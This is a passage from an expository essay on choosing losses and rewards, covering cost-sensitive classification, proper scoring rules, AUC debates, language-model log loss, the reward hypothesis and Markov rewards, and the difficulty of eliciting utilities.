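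Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that it is easy to write down a table of costs that contradicts itself. A widely used data set on German loan applicants came with these costs:

| Decision | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Grant the loan | 5 | 0 |

Elkan objects that refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash flow whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries in the top row should be equal. The cost of 1 is a profit the bank failed to make, while the cost of 5 is money it lost. In his example, a bank with one applicant in each of the table's four cells ends up 4 worse off, and a bank that lends to four customers who all repay ends up 4 better off. These outcomes differ by 8, but the table gives them costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

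His criticism applies to the totals but not to the decisions, because the table lists regrets, and converting losses to regrets doesn't change which action has the lowest expected loss. If refusing a loan costs 0 in both cases and a repaid loan costs −1, the bank should refuse when the chance of default exceeds 1/6, and the published table gives the same threshold. The bank would make a mistake only if it used the table to calculate its profits or to compare different groups of applicants.

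Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and loses it $20 if it was legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15% and a $5,000 payment when it is above about 2.3%, and no single accuracy figure could reflect both thresholds.

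Elkan recommends training a classifier to estimate probabilities and applying the costs afterwards, so that the classifier doesn't need retraining when the costs change. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. He notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, the type that Androutsopoulos and colleagues used for spam, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although they usually rank cases in the right order. He suggests finding the best threshold for these classifiers by experiment. The software library scikit-learn includes a tool for this, which its documentation demonstrates on the German loan data.

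### Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule is a loss for stated probabilities. A forecaster states a probability p that it will rain, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Using the absolute error |p − y| as the penalty encourages forecasters to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for stating 70%, but only 0.3 for stating 100%.

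Squaring the error removes this incentive. The expected penalty becomes 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.3 for saying 100%, and 70% is the best answer. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never lower their expected penalty by misstating their beliefs, and strictly proper if misstating them always raises it. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the squared version to Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 as a score that dishonest forecasters could not "play". Log loss is also strictly proper. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses log loss.

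Small changes to a proper score can make it improper. Weather forecasters often rescale their average score so that 0 matches a reference forecast, such as the historical average, and 1 is perfect. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that these rescaled scores are generally improper even when the original is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from dishonesty becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

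Under every strictly proper score, the true probability is the best forecast on average. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that these scores can still rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is, so users should choose a score to suit the application. Suppose a flood has a true probability of 1%, and Ann puts it at 0.01% and Bob at 5%. On average, Ann does better under the Brier score and Bob does better under the logarithmic score.

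| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, 0.01% | 0.0100 | 0.092 |
| Bob, 5% | 0.0115 | 0.081 |

Ann has the better Brier score and Bob has the better log loss, but which forecast is more useful depends on the decision. A town that should evacuate when the risk exceeds 0.5% would wrongly stay put if it relied on Ann's forecast. A farmer who should move equipment when the risk exceeds 3% would move it needlessly if he relied on Bob's.

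Both scores are averages over decisions of this kind. Let t be the threshold for acting, and set the cost of a false alarm at t and the cost of a miss at 1 − t, so that F/(F + M) equals t. Adding up these costs with equal weight on every threshold between 0 and 1 gives half the Brier score. Weighting each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)) instead gives log loss, which therefore puts far more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Someone who uses the Brier score implicitly assumes that every threshold matters equally, which is a poor assumption for floods.

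### Losses as assumptions about noise

A loss can also come from a belief about the data, without any claim about how harmful errors are. Suppose each measurement y is a true value a plus random noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the probability density of y is proportional to exp(−(y − a)²/2σ²), where σ measures the spread. The negative logarithm of this density is (y − a)²/2σ² plus a constant. So the value of a that minimises total squared error also makes the data most probable, and statisticians call it the maximum likelihood estimate. In the same way, absolute error corresponds to Laplace noise, which gives y a density proportional to exp(−|y − a|/b), where b measures the spread.

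Normal and Laplace noise differ mainly in how often they produce large errors. With σ and b both equal to 1, an error of 8 has e⁻³² (about one 80-trillionth) of the density of no error under normal noise, and e⁻⁸ (about one 3,000th) under Laplace noise. A statistician who assumes normal noise must therefore move the estimate a long way towards an outlier such as the 12, while one who assumes Laplace noise need not.

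The likelihood reading and the decision reading can call for different losses in the same problem. An engineer might know that a sensor has Laplace noise and that the damage from a wrong setting grows with the square of the error. The engineer should combine the Laplace likelihood with prior beliefs to get a probability distribution over the true value, then choose the mean of that distribution, because the mean minimises expected squared error. Minimising absolute error on the readings would account for the noise but ignore the damage.

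Gutmann points out that maximum likelihood also follows from 0–1 loss on the parameters, if every value is equally probable beforehand. This would be an odd preference, since a tiny error in a parameter would be as bad as a huge one. People who use maximum likelihood rarely hold that preference, so their choice of method is weak evidence of what they value.

### Losses chosen for convenience

John Langford, a machine learning researcher, wrote on his blog that some people in his field see the loss as part of the problem, to be identified before choosing a method, while others see it as part of the solution, chosen to make the optimisation tractable. Langford preferred the first view and said that the second seemed like looking for keys where the light is, not where they fell. He mentioned a contestant who would have won a competition if log loss had not penalised them so heavily for a single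 case, in which they had rated the true answer very improbable. Langford doubted that this error mattered so much in the real problem.

One commenter replied that log loss can come from the problem. If the job is to send data over a wire, a good code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome of probability p, so an outcome rated at one in a million needs about 20 bits. Langford answered that he wasn't claiming any particular loss was always inappropriate.

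In another post, Langford suggested starting from the quantity one wants, such as the mean or the median, and then finding a loss that yields it. A commenter thought this was backwards, because the loss is the negative of the user's utility and should come first. Langford accepted that people often start from a loss, but said that newcomers can find it hard to specify theirs, and that a list of losses with known meanings helps them. The commenter is right about what justifies a loss, but Langford's list is useful to someone who knows they want the median and can't say how bad each error would be.

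Another reader defended convenient losses by citing *Large margin classifiers*, a paper by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe on what happens when a surrogate loss replaces 0–1 loss. Their longer article, *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006), gives the general result. A classifier gives each case a score and predicts "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. The margin is the score when the right answer is "yes" and minus the score when it is "no", so a positive margin means a correct prediction. These are three common surrogates for a margin m:

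- hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which support vector machines use;
- exponential loss, e⁻ᵐ, which the AdaBoost algorithm uses;
- logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is log loss applied to a score.

All three are convex, meaning that their graphs never curve downwards, and this makes them much easier to minimise than a count of errors.

Bartlett and colleagues call a surrogate classification-calibrated if, whenever the probability of "yes" differs from 50%, a score with the wrong sign has a higher expected loss than the best score. They prove that a convex surrogate meets this condition if and only if it is differentiable at a margin of zero and its slope there is negative. When the condition holds, a classifier's error rate approaches the lowest possible value as its expected surrogate loss approaches its own lowest possible value.

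The condition can fail for a loss that looks reasonable. One of their examples equals e⁻²ᵐ for negative margins and e⁻ᵐ for positive ones. It is convex and always decreasing, but its graph has a kink at zero. If the probability of "yes" is anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, such as 40%, the best score under this loss is zero, which gives no prediction.

The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a classifier that can represent any function. With a limited classifier, minimizing a calibrated surrogate can get most cases wrong. Suppose 90% of cases have a measurement of 1 and the answer "yes", and the other 10% have a measurement of 10 and the answer "no". The classifier's score is a fixed number w times the measurement. Any positive w gets 90% of cases right. But average hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.1, where it is 0.99, and that classifier gets 90% of cases wrong. Hinge loss grows with the size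 of a wrong score, so the few cases with a measurement of 10 outweigh all the others.

The guarantee also concerns the error rate, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. For the train wheels, the railway needs to know whether the probability of a crack, p, is above 5%. The best score under hinge loss is −1 for any p between 0 and 50%, so it is the same for a wheel at 1% and a wheel at 20%. Someone who trains with ordinary hinge loss has therefore treated the two errors as equally bad before making any decision. They can weight the errors unequally in the training loss instead, but must then retrain whenever the weights change. The best score under exponential loss is ½ log(p/(1 − p)), from which the railway can recover p and apply its own threshold.

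### The area under the ROC curve

Researchers who don't know the costs often want a measure that doesn't require them. The ROC curve plots the share of true cases a classifier catches against the share of false cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

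Two classifiers with the same AUC can suit quite different users. Suppose 10 of 100 cases are true. Classifier A gives six true cases the highest scores and the other 94 cases the same lower score. Classifier B gives all ten true cases and 36 false ones the same high score, and the other 54 cases lower scores. Both have an AUC of 0.8. If the loss is 19 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the lowest total loss is 76 with A, from four misses, and 36 with B, from 36 false alarms. If the loss is 9 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss, as for the spam filter, the lowest total is 4 with A and 10 with B, because B's user does best to ignore it and never act, which misses all ten true cases.

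Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, makes a deeper objection to the AUC. He supposes that users choose the best threshold for their costs, and asks what average over costs would reproduce the AUC. That average depends on how the classifier's own scores are distributed, so comparing two classifiers by AUC means averaging over a different set of cost ratios for each. Hand compares this to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on the person's height. How bad a miss is depends on the problem, so it shouldn't change with the classifier.

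Hand proposed a replacement, the H measure, which uses the same distribution of costs for every classifier. His default distribution is centred on equal costs and gives a cost ratio of 19 to 1 about a fifth as much weight as equal costs. That makes it a questionable default for inspecting train wheels, though Hand says researchers who have their own view of the costs should use a distribution that reflects it.

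Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They accept Hand's derivation but reject his assumption that users always find the best threshold, which they consider too optimistic. Instead they set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case and draw the costs separately, with every cost proportion equally likely. If half the cases are true, the expected loss is then

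(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4.

The costs no longer depend on the classifier, so a higher AUC always means a lower expected loss. Yet under this formula even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because the threshold is chosen without regard to the costs. Flach and colleagues have shown that the AUC is coherent for users who set thresholds at random, but few users would want their classifiers judged that way. Hand's objection still holds for anyone who sets thresholds based on costs. For them, Flach and colleagues recommend the area under the cost curve, which averages the lowest achievable loss over a fixed range of conditions. Neither side disputes that the AUC is a sound measure of ranking, which is enough if the task is to decide which cases to look at first.

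### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its basic training minimises log loss on the token that came next. Gutmann shows that expected log loss has two parts. One is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable they are and which no model can reduce. The other measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the model's probabilities would match how often each token follows a given passage in the training text.

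Log loss is a good measure of how well a model predicts text, and predicting text well can require a lot of knowledge. A model that gives "Canberra" a high probability after "The capital of Australia is" has learned a fact. But the model is trained to predict what people wrote, whether or not it is true. If 30% of the writers in the training text wrote "Sydney" there, the model with the lowest loss would give "Sydney" a probability of 30%.

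The loss also doesn't depend on how harmful a wrong word would be. Gutmann describes log loss as local, because it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Suppose a leaflet reads "take 50 milligrams" and two models each give "milligrams" a probability of 0.6. The first gives most of the remaining probability to "mg" and the second to "grams". Both have a log loss of 0.51 on that word, although the second model could recommend a dose a thousand times too high.

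Averaging makes such errors hard to see. If one word in a thousand is critical, and a model's probability for it falls from 0.9 to 0.001, the average log loss rises by only about 0.007. Slightly better prediction of punctuation could cancel that out. A lower loss on the same text means better prediction on average, but a user who needs correct doses has to test for them separately.

Log loss doesn't determine how the trained model turns its probabilities into text. Always choosing the most probable word would minimise 0–1 loss on each word, while drawing words at random in proportion to their probabilities would imitate the variety of the training text. In the leaflet example, both models produce "milligrams" under the first method, but with random drawing the second model produces "grams" up to 40% of the time.

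## Can every goal be written as a sum of rewards?

The losses described so far score one answer at a time, but a reinforcement learning agent maximises a sum of rewards. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

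*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues, suggests that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This is a claim about where abilities come from, while the reward hypothesis is about which goals rewards can express. Either could be true without the other. For example, a reward might perfectly express the goal of writing a good novel even though no agent learns to write by pursuing it.

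### Preferences over whole histories

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives Sutton's sentence a precise meaning. A history is the sequence of observations and actions since the agent started. A goal is a preference relation over gambles whose outcomes are finite histories. The goal does not depend on the environment, which only limits which histories can occur. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the gamble over histories it produces is always at least as good as the other's.

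This definition can leave two policies unranked, even for a person who can compare any two histories. If one policy's running total alternates between 1 and −1 forever and another's is always 0, neither total ever stays above the other.

If the person's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward hypothesis follows almost at once. Define the reward for a step as the change it makes to the utility of the history:

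reward = u(history including the new step) − u(history before it).

These rewards add up to the utility of the full history minus the utility of the starting point. Suppose the owner of the can-collecting robot wants exactly two cans, because her bag holds two. A history is worth 0 to her with no cans or one can, 10 with two cans and 4 with three. The rewards are then 0 for the first can, 10 for the second and −6 for the third.

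A reward of this kind can depend on anything that has ever happened. In general the agent would need to remember its whole history, and a limited agent or observer may be unable to compute the reward. Standard algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points out that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

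### What makes a Markov reward possible

For a Markov reward to exist, preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In the easiest case to understand, where γ is 1, a person facing a fair coin toss between any two histories must not care which of them has an extra step added to its start.

Suppose a holiday is worth 10, a dull week 2 and a day of waiting −1, and a gamble gives an even chance of the holiday or the dull week. If the wait comes before the holiday, the gamble is worth ½ × (10 − 1) + ½ × 2 = 5.5. If it comes before the dull week, the gamble is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (2 − 1) = 5.5.

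Many people would rather delay the dull week than the holiday, and a discount factor below 1 allows for that. With γ = 0.9, the holiday is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 after a wait, and the dull week is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. If a fair coin decides between the holiday and the dull week, the gamble is worth 5.4 when only the dull week is delayed and 5 when only the holiday is. The axiom requires indifference between the two gambles when the delayed history has probability 1/(1 + γ), here 10/19, and the other has probability 9/19. Both gambles are then worth about 5.16. In other words, placing a step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t), which may vary with the step but not with the histories.

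*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step, such that a history that starts with t and continues with h has the utility

u(th) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

To derive the formula from the axioms, we set the utility of the empty history to 0 and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. We then apply the fifth axiom to h and the empty history and multiply both sides of the indifference by 1 + γ(t), which gives u(th) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Expanding u(h) in the same way, one step at a time, gives the discounted sum of rewards.

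Because the value of the empty history is fixed at 0, the zero point can't be moved, and only the scale of the rewards is arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every reward can therefore change what an agent should do, whereas adding the same amount to every entry of the spam table changed nothing. Suppose a robot can finish a job in two steps, for rewards of −1 and 5, or idle for ten steps at −1 each. Without discounting, finishing totals 4 and idling totals −10, so the robot should finish. If 2 is added to every reward, finishing totals 8 and idling totals 10, so it should idle.

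If the other four axioms hold and γ can be any positive number, the fifth is equivalent to requiring that a person who prefers one future to another prefers it whatever step comes first. People who like variety violate this condition, because they want curry for dinner after a pasta lunch and pasta after a curry lunch.

### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

David Abel and colleagues published a small example of such a goal in 2021. In one version, an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and presses a red or a green button in each. The designer wants it to press red in one room and green in the other, but doesn't mind which room gets which. Here r₁ denotes the rewards in room 1 and r₂ those in room 2.

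| Button in room 1, room 2 | Wanted? | Reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green | Yes | r₁(red) + r₂(green) |
| Green, red | Yes | r₁(green) + r₂(red) |
| Red, red | No | r₁(red) + r₂(red) |
| Green, green | No | r₁(green) + r₂(green) |

The rewards of the two wanted policies add up to r₁(red) + r₁(green) + r₂(red) + r₂(green), and so do those of the two unwanted ones. If each wanted policy earned more than either unwanted one, the wanted pair would have a larger total, so no Markov reward can rank them that way. Discounting doesn't change this, because each room's weight is the same under all four policies.

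The designer can make one of the wanted policies the best. For example, a reward of 1 for red in room 1 and 1 for green in room 2 gives that policy 2 per round trip. But the other wanted policy then earns 0, while each unwanted policy earns 1.

Letting the reward depend on the previous action solves the problem. If the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it presses a different button from last time, both wanted policies earn 1 at every step after the first and both unwanted ones earn nothing. This reward is Markov if the state includes the last button pressed, so whether a goal has a Markov reward depends on what the designer counts as part of the state.

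Abel and Ho informally restate the 2021 result as holding in every finite environment. This is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, a designer can always give a reward of 1 to the acceptable actions and 0 to the rest. It is safer to say that some environments have goals that no Markov reward expresses.

Abel and colleagues also considered goals about situations that never arise. For example, a designer might want a robot that would call for help in a room it never enters. Two policies that differ only in that room produce identical histories, so *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* excludes such goals by assumption. This seems a small loss, because a designer who cares what the robot would do in that room presumably thinks it might end up there. If the model of the environment gives the robot some probability of entering the room, the histories differ, and a reward can separate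 the two policies.

### What a discount factor commits a designer to

The theorem allows a different discount factor for each step. A factor of 0 marks the end of an episode, since nothing after it counts. If the factor is 1 at every step, the rewards are simply added up. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, also allows factors above 1 for actions, such as investments, that increase the value of whatever comes later.

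Most practitioners use one constant discount factor below 1, which is a much stronger assumption. It implies that a delay of one day matters equally whenever it comes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the example of a person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when day 100 arrives. If value is proportional to money, a constant daily discount factor γ favours waiting whenever 110γ exceeds 100, or γ is above about 0.91. This comparison is the same on day 0 as on day 100, so no constant factor produces both choices.

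Designers often choose the discount factor for reasons unrelated to patience. Discounted sums are easier to work with than the average reward over an unlimited future, and Abel and Ho suggest that the field adopted its usual assumptions partly for this convenience. But even a factor of 0.99 gives a reward 500 steps away less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one.

### Goals about the total

A robot's owner who wants exactly two cans has a goal about the total. Her preferences can satisfy the four utility axioms, but they violate the fifth axiom because she wants the robot to get another can when it has one but not when it has two.

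Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, handle such goals by adding a running total, which they call stock, to the state. In one example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple, and the designer's utility is minus the distance of the final stock from zero. The agent should therefore collect three apples if the stock starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. They also trained a single agent to reach various specified scores in the video game Pong.

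With no discounting and a limited number of steps, their method can optimise any expected utility of the total reward. Without stock, dynamic programming can optimise only linear and exponential utilities. Exponential utilities work because eˣ⁺ʸ = eˣ × eʸ, so what the agent has already earned multiplies the value of every possible future by the same positive number, which doesn't change how those futures rank.

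Discounting over an unlimited future causes problems for some goals. Suppose that at each step an agent can either wait, which gives no reward, or take a reward of 1 and stop. The goal is to maximise the probability that the total is above zero. Waiting one more step doesn't lower that probability, because any reward taken later still makes the total positive. An agent that reasons this way at every step waits forever and never gets the reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues use this example to show why their guarantee for the discounted case excludes utilities with sudden jumps.

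### Goals about averages and risk

Some goals violate the independence axiom, and no reward can express them, even one that depends on the entire history. One such goal is to maximise conditional value-at-risk, which is the average outcome over the worst cases, for example the worst 10%. Gneiting noted that no suitable loss exists for this risk measure.

An investor who ranks options by the average of their worst tenth of outcomes prefers a sure 3 to a gamble with a 95% chance of 5 and a 5% chance of 0, because the gamble's worst tenth averages 2.5. If a coin toss decides whether the investor gets the chosen option or receives 5, the worst tenth averages 3 with the sure amount and 3.75 with the gamble. The investor then prefers the gamble, although the coin toss changed both options in the same way.

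Ávila Pires and colleagues can still optimise this measure, using a method from 2011. For a fixed threshold, they maximise the threshold minus ten times the expected shortfall below it, which is an expected utility. They then search for the best threshold, which in the example is 3 for the sure amount and 5 for the gamble. The investor therefore has a different utility function for each threshold, and no single one covers all choices.

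Penalizing variance can even make someone prefer a sure 0 to an even chance of 0 or 10. If they score gambles by the mean minus three times the variance, this gamble scores 5 − 75 = −70, while a sure 0 scores 0. No utility function can produce that preference and also rank a sure 10 above a sure 0. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* describes an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then picks 0 or 1 itself. With a large enough variance penalty, it should pick the opposite of what it received. The paper attributes this problem to the fifth axiom. Adding the first reward to the state fixes that case, but not the preference for a sure 0.

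Many goals involve several quantities, such as the doses of a toxic substance that different workers receive. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's a matter of timescale* that a designer with a non-linear utility must also specify where to apply it. Suppose the harm to a worker is the square of the dose, and two workers share a job.

| Schedule | Harm from each daily dose | Harm from each worker's total | Harm from each worker's expected total |
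|---|---|---|---|
| Each works one day, with a dose of 3 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Both work both days, with a dose of 2 each day | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| A coin picks one to do it all in a day, with a dose of 5 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |

Each measure ranks a different schedule best. If harm were proportional to the dose, all three would rank the coin toss best because it has the lowest total dose.

Harm from daily doses can be written as a sum of Markov rewards. Harm from actual totals satisfies the four utility axioms, but a step-by-step reward for it needs running totals in the state. Harm from expected totals violates the independence axiom. Giving the whole job to one worker scores 25 whichever worker it is, so independence requires a coin toss between the two workers to be equally bad, but the coin toss scores 12.5. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, and they can keep independence by treating "chosen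 by lot" and "chosen by the boss" as different histories. But one worker still receives a dose of 5, which a measure based on expected totals does not take into account.

Mertens and colleagues simulated a 30-day roster with three workers and found that optimising for expected totals protected the two more experienced workers to the detriment of the third. They used a different learning algorithm for each measure and only three random seeds, so the arithmetic is stronger evidence of the conflict than the simulation is.

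Limits on averages also break independence. Suppose a courier must deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping expected noise at 1 or below. The quiet route delivers 5 parcels without noise, and the loud route delivers 10 with a noise of 2, so the courier must take the quiet one. If a coin flip decides whether the courier goes out, the loud route averages 5 parcels and a noise of 1, which is within the limit and better than the quiet route's average of 2.5 parcels.

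*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* objects that, under goals like this, the right way to continue depends on things that might have happened but didn't. Once the coin has sent the courier out, the loud route is acceptable only because the courier might have stayed at home. The objection is convincing for a single day but weaker for a firm with an annual noise allowance, because the firm's quiet days actually happen. The firm can include the year's noise so far in the state and attach a large penalty to exceeding the allowance.

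### Options on a par

Each of the goals above gives some ranking of any two gambles. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some pairs of options have no ranking of the usual kind, even for a person who knows everything relevant. Goodman (2021) sets out Chang's "small improvement argument" in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. Someone tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream makes the pie tastier than it was, but the person still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. The plain pie and the sorbet can't have been equally tasty, because then adding cream would have made the pie tastier than the sorbet. Chang says that such options are on a par, meaning that they can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equal.

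No single utility function can reproduce this pattern. If neither the plain pie nor the sorbet has higher utility, their utilities are equal. The pie with cream has higher utility than the plain pie, so it must also have higher utility than the sorbet. Someone who considers two options on a par therefore violates completeness.

Options are incommensurable if they have no common unit of measurement. This is a much weaker claim than saying they are on a par. Goodman notes that we may have no unit for comparing an evening of television with falling in love, yet find the choice easy. Incommensurability doesn't rule out a utility function either, because von Neumann and Morgenstern derive their numbers from preferences between gambles and don't need a prior unit.

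One reply to Chang is that the person is merely unsure. She answers that people have authority over what tastes good to them. But someone could easily notice the cream when comparing two slices of pie, yet judge pie against sorbet only roughly. Rough judgement would produce the same answers even if an exact ranking existed. "Tastier" may also be vague, with no fact of the matter in close cases.

It is also possible to accept the pattern and represent it with several utility functions. One function might rate the plain pie 5, the pie with cream 6 and the sorbet 8, and another might rate them 8, 9 and 5. They agree that cream improves the pie and disagree about the sorbet. This gives the right pattern of preferences, though it doesn't show whether the disputed options are on a par or simply can't be compared. (Whether a person with such incomplete preferences is irrational is a separate dispute.)

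Chang thinks people can resolve a hard choice by committing to one option, and the commitment gives them a reason they didn't have before. Goodman concludes that there are choices AI "cannot, and should not, resolve". When options are on a par, the designer has no existing utility function to copy. But the designer can commit to one option and write down the resulting utility function, or build a system that consults a person whenever its utility functions rank the options differently.

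### Policies that choose at random

Many reinforcement learning systems maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. They choose action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the value of taking a and continuing from there, and β controls how strongly they favour better actions. This is called a softmax policy, or Boltzmann policy. The bonus is 1/β times the entropy of the choice.

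The bonus conflicts with independence. If two actions both have a value of 10 and β is 1, the bonus is log 2, so the state is worth about 10.69. A coin toss that imposed the same two outcomes would be worth only 10.

Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. The independence axiom applies only to randomness in the environment, and two other axioms govern the agent's own choices. The main one, independence of irrelevant alternatives, has one condition on the policy and one on values:

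- The ratio of the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose without it.

The other axiom is that better actions get higher probabilities and that improving an action never lowers the value of the state. With at least three actions, these conditions imply both the Boltzmann policy and the entropy bonus. The exponential appears because the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, while the differences in value add. So the function ψ that turns differences into odds must satisfy ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing solutions to this equation are exponentials.

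Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose, and acknowledges that the condition linking probability to lost value is a strong assumption on which much of the result depends. The axioms give poor results when options are near-duplicates. In his example, a language model has 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other, and the policy gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability. The bonus is also misleading in this case. With β at 1, having ten paraphrases instead of one raises the value of the state by log 11 − log 2, or about 1.7, even though the extra paraphrases add no meaningful choice.

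Sutton's hypothesis, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* defines it, also doesn't cover the goal of an agent that values choice for its own sake. A free choice and an imposed coin toss can lead to the same histories with the same probabilities, so a preference between them isn't a preference over histories.

### From a preference to a reward

A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Abel and Ho treat rewards as notation for a preference over policies, so two different reward functions can mean the same thing if they express the same preference.

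They describe a runner with a long-term marathon goal who adds a daily reward for improving on the previous day's time. If the runner gains a point for each minute of improvement and loses a point for each minute of decline, slowing down by ten minutes and then recovering brings no net gain. Without the penalty, the same cycle earns ten points each time, and the best policy is to repeat it. A 1999 theorem shows that, in general, extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they equal the change in a score assigned to each state, with suitable discounting. Other extra rewards may change it.

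On this view, a designer can judge a reward function only by comparing the policies it favours with the ones the designer prefers, so the preferences have to come first. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* includes an algorithm that constructs the reward function for a person whose preferences satisfy all five axioms. The algorithm sorts every possible step, and every step taken twice in a row, from worst to best. It then finds the utility of each by finding an equivalent gamble, as in the email example. It calculates the discount factor, γ, by comparing the utility of taking a step once with that of taking it twice. If one day of waiting is worth −1 and two are worth −1.9, the second day adds −0.9, so γ is 0.9.

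With 10 possible observations and 2 actions, there are 20 possible steps and about 40 items to sort. Sorting them takes roughly 200 comparisons, and finding each equivalent gamble to within 1% takes about seven more questions, for a total of nearly 500. The paper calls the algorithm efficient because the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps. But a robot whose camera has just 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible observations, so the algorithm would need more than 10³⁰ questions.

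Watching the person's choices instead of asking questions doesn't fully determine the reward either. Pitis points out that for a Boltzmann policy, doubling every reward and halving β gives the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell from choices alone how much someone cares and how consistently they act on it. In practice, the robot's owner has to write a short formula, such as one point per can, and apply it to every observation the camera could produce. The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists if her preferences satisfy the axioms, but it gives her no reason to think her formula is the right one.

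## Why do people find it hard to put numbers on what they want?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern method works out utilities from people's answers to questions. The email user's answer of 80% implied that hiding a legitimate email was five times as bad as letting spam through. An answer of u gives a ratio of 1/(1 − u), so near 100% a small change in the answer changes the ratio a great deal. An answer of 99% gives a ratio of 100 and an answer of 99.9% gives 1,000, and most people would struggle to say which of the two they meant.

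People find it hard to be precise about what they want. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have found that people's answers also depend on how the question is asked, in ways that are inconsistent with any utility function.

### Allais's two choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which sensible people seem to violate expected utility. *Prospect Theory* (1979), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, reports how 72 people answered a version with smaller prizes. Each option below is a lottery with 100 tickets, and the prizes are in Israeli pounds. People chose between A and B, and between C and D.

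| Option | Tickets 1–33 | Tickets 34–99 | Ticket 100 | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 2,400 | 0 | 18% |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 82% |
| C | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 83% |
| D | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 | 17% |

Tickets 34 to 99 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. On the other tickets, A matches C and B matches D. The independence axiom therefore requires anyone who prefers B to A to prefer D to C. With u(0) set to 0, preferring B to A means that

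u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400), or 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500).

Preferring C to D implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both choices. Yet 61% of the participants made both. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the 1979 paper's questions with about 4,000 people in 19 countries and found the same pattern for most questions, though it was often weaker.

Leonard Savage made the same pair of choices when he first saw Allais's problem. He then laid out the options by ticket number, as in the table, and decided that he had made a mistake. Others stand by their choices, because winning nothing after turning down a sure 2,400 feels worse than winning nothing in a lottery that usually pays nothing. They can still satisfy the independence axiom by counting these as different outcomes, but their utility function then has to depend on what they turned down as well as what they received.

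In the experiment in *Uncertainty Equivalents* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2011), expected utility described people well when every option was risky, but failed for about 40% of them when an option was close to certain. This is a problem for anyone measuring utilities, because the standard questions compare a gamble with a sure thing.

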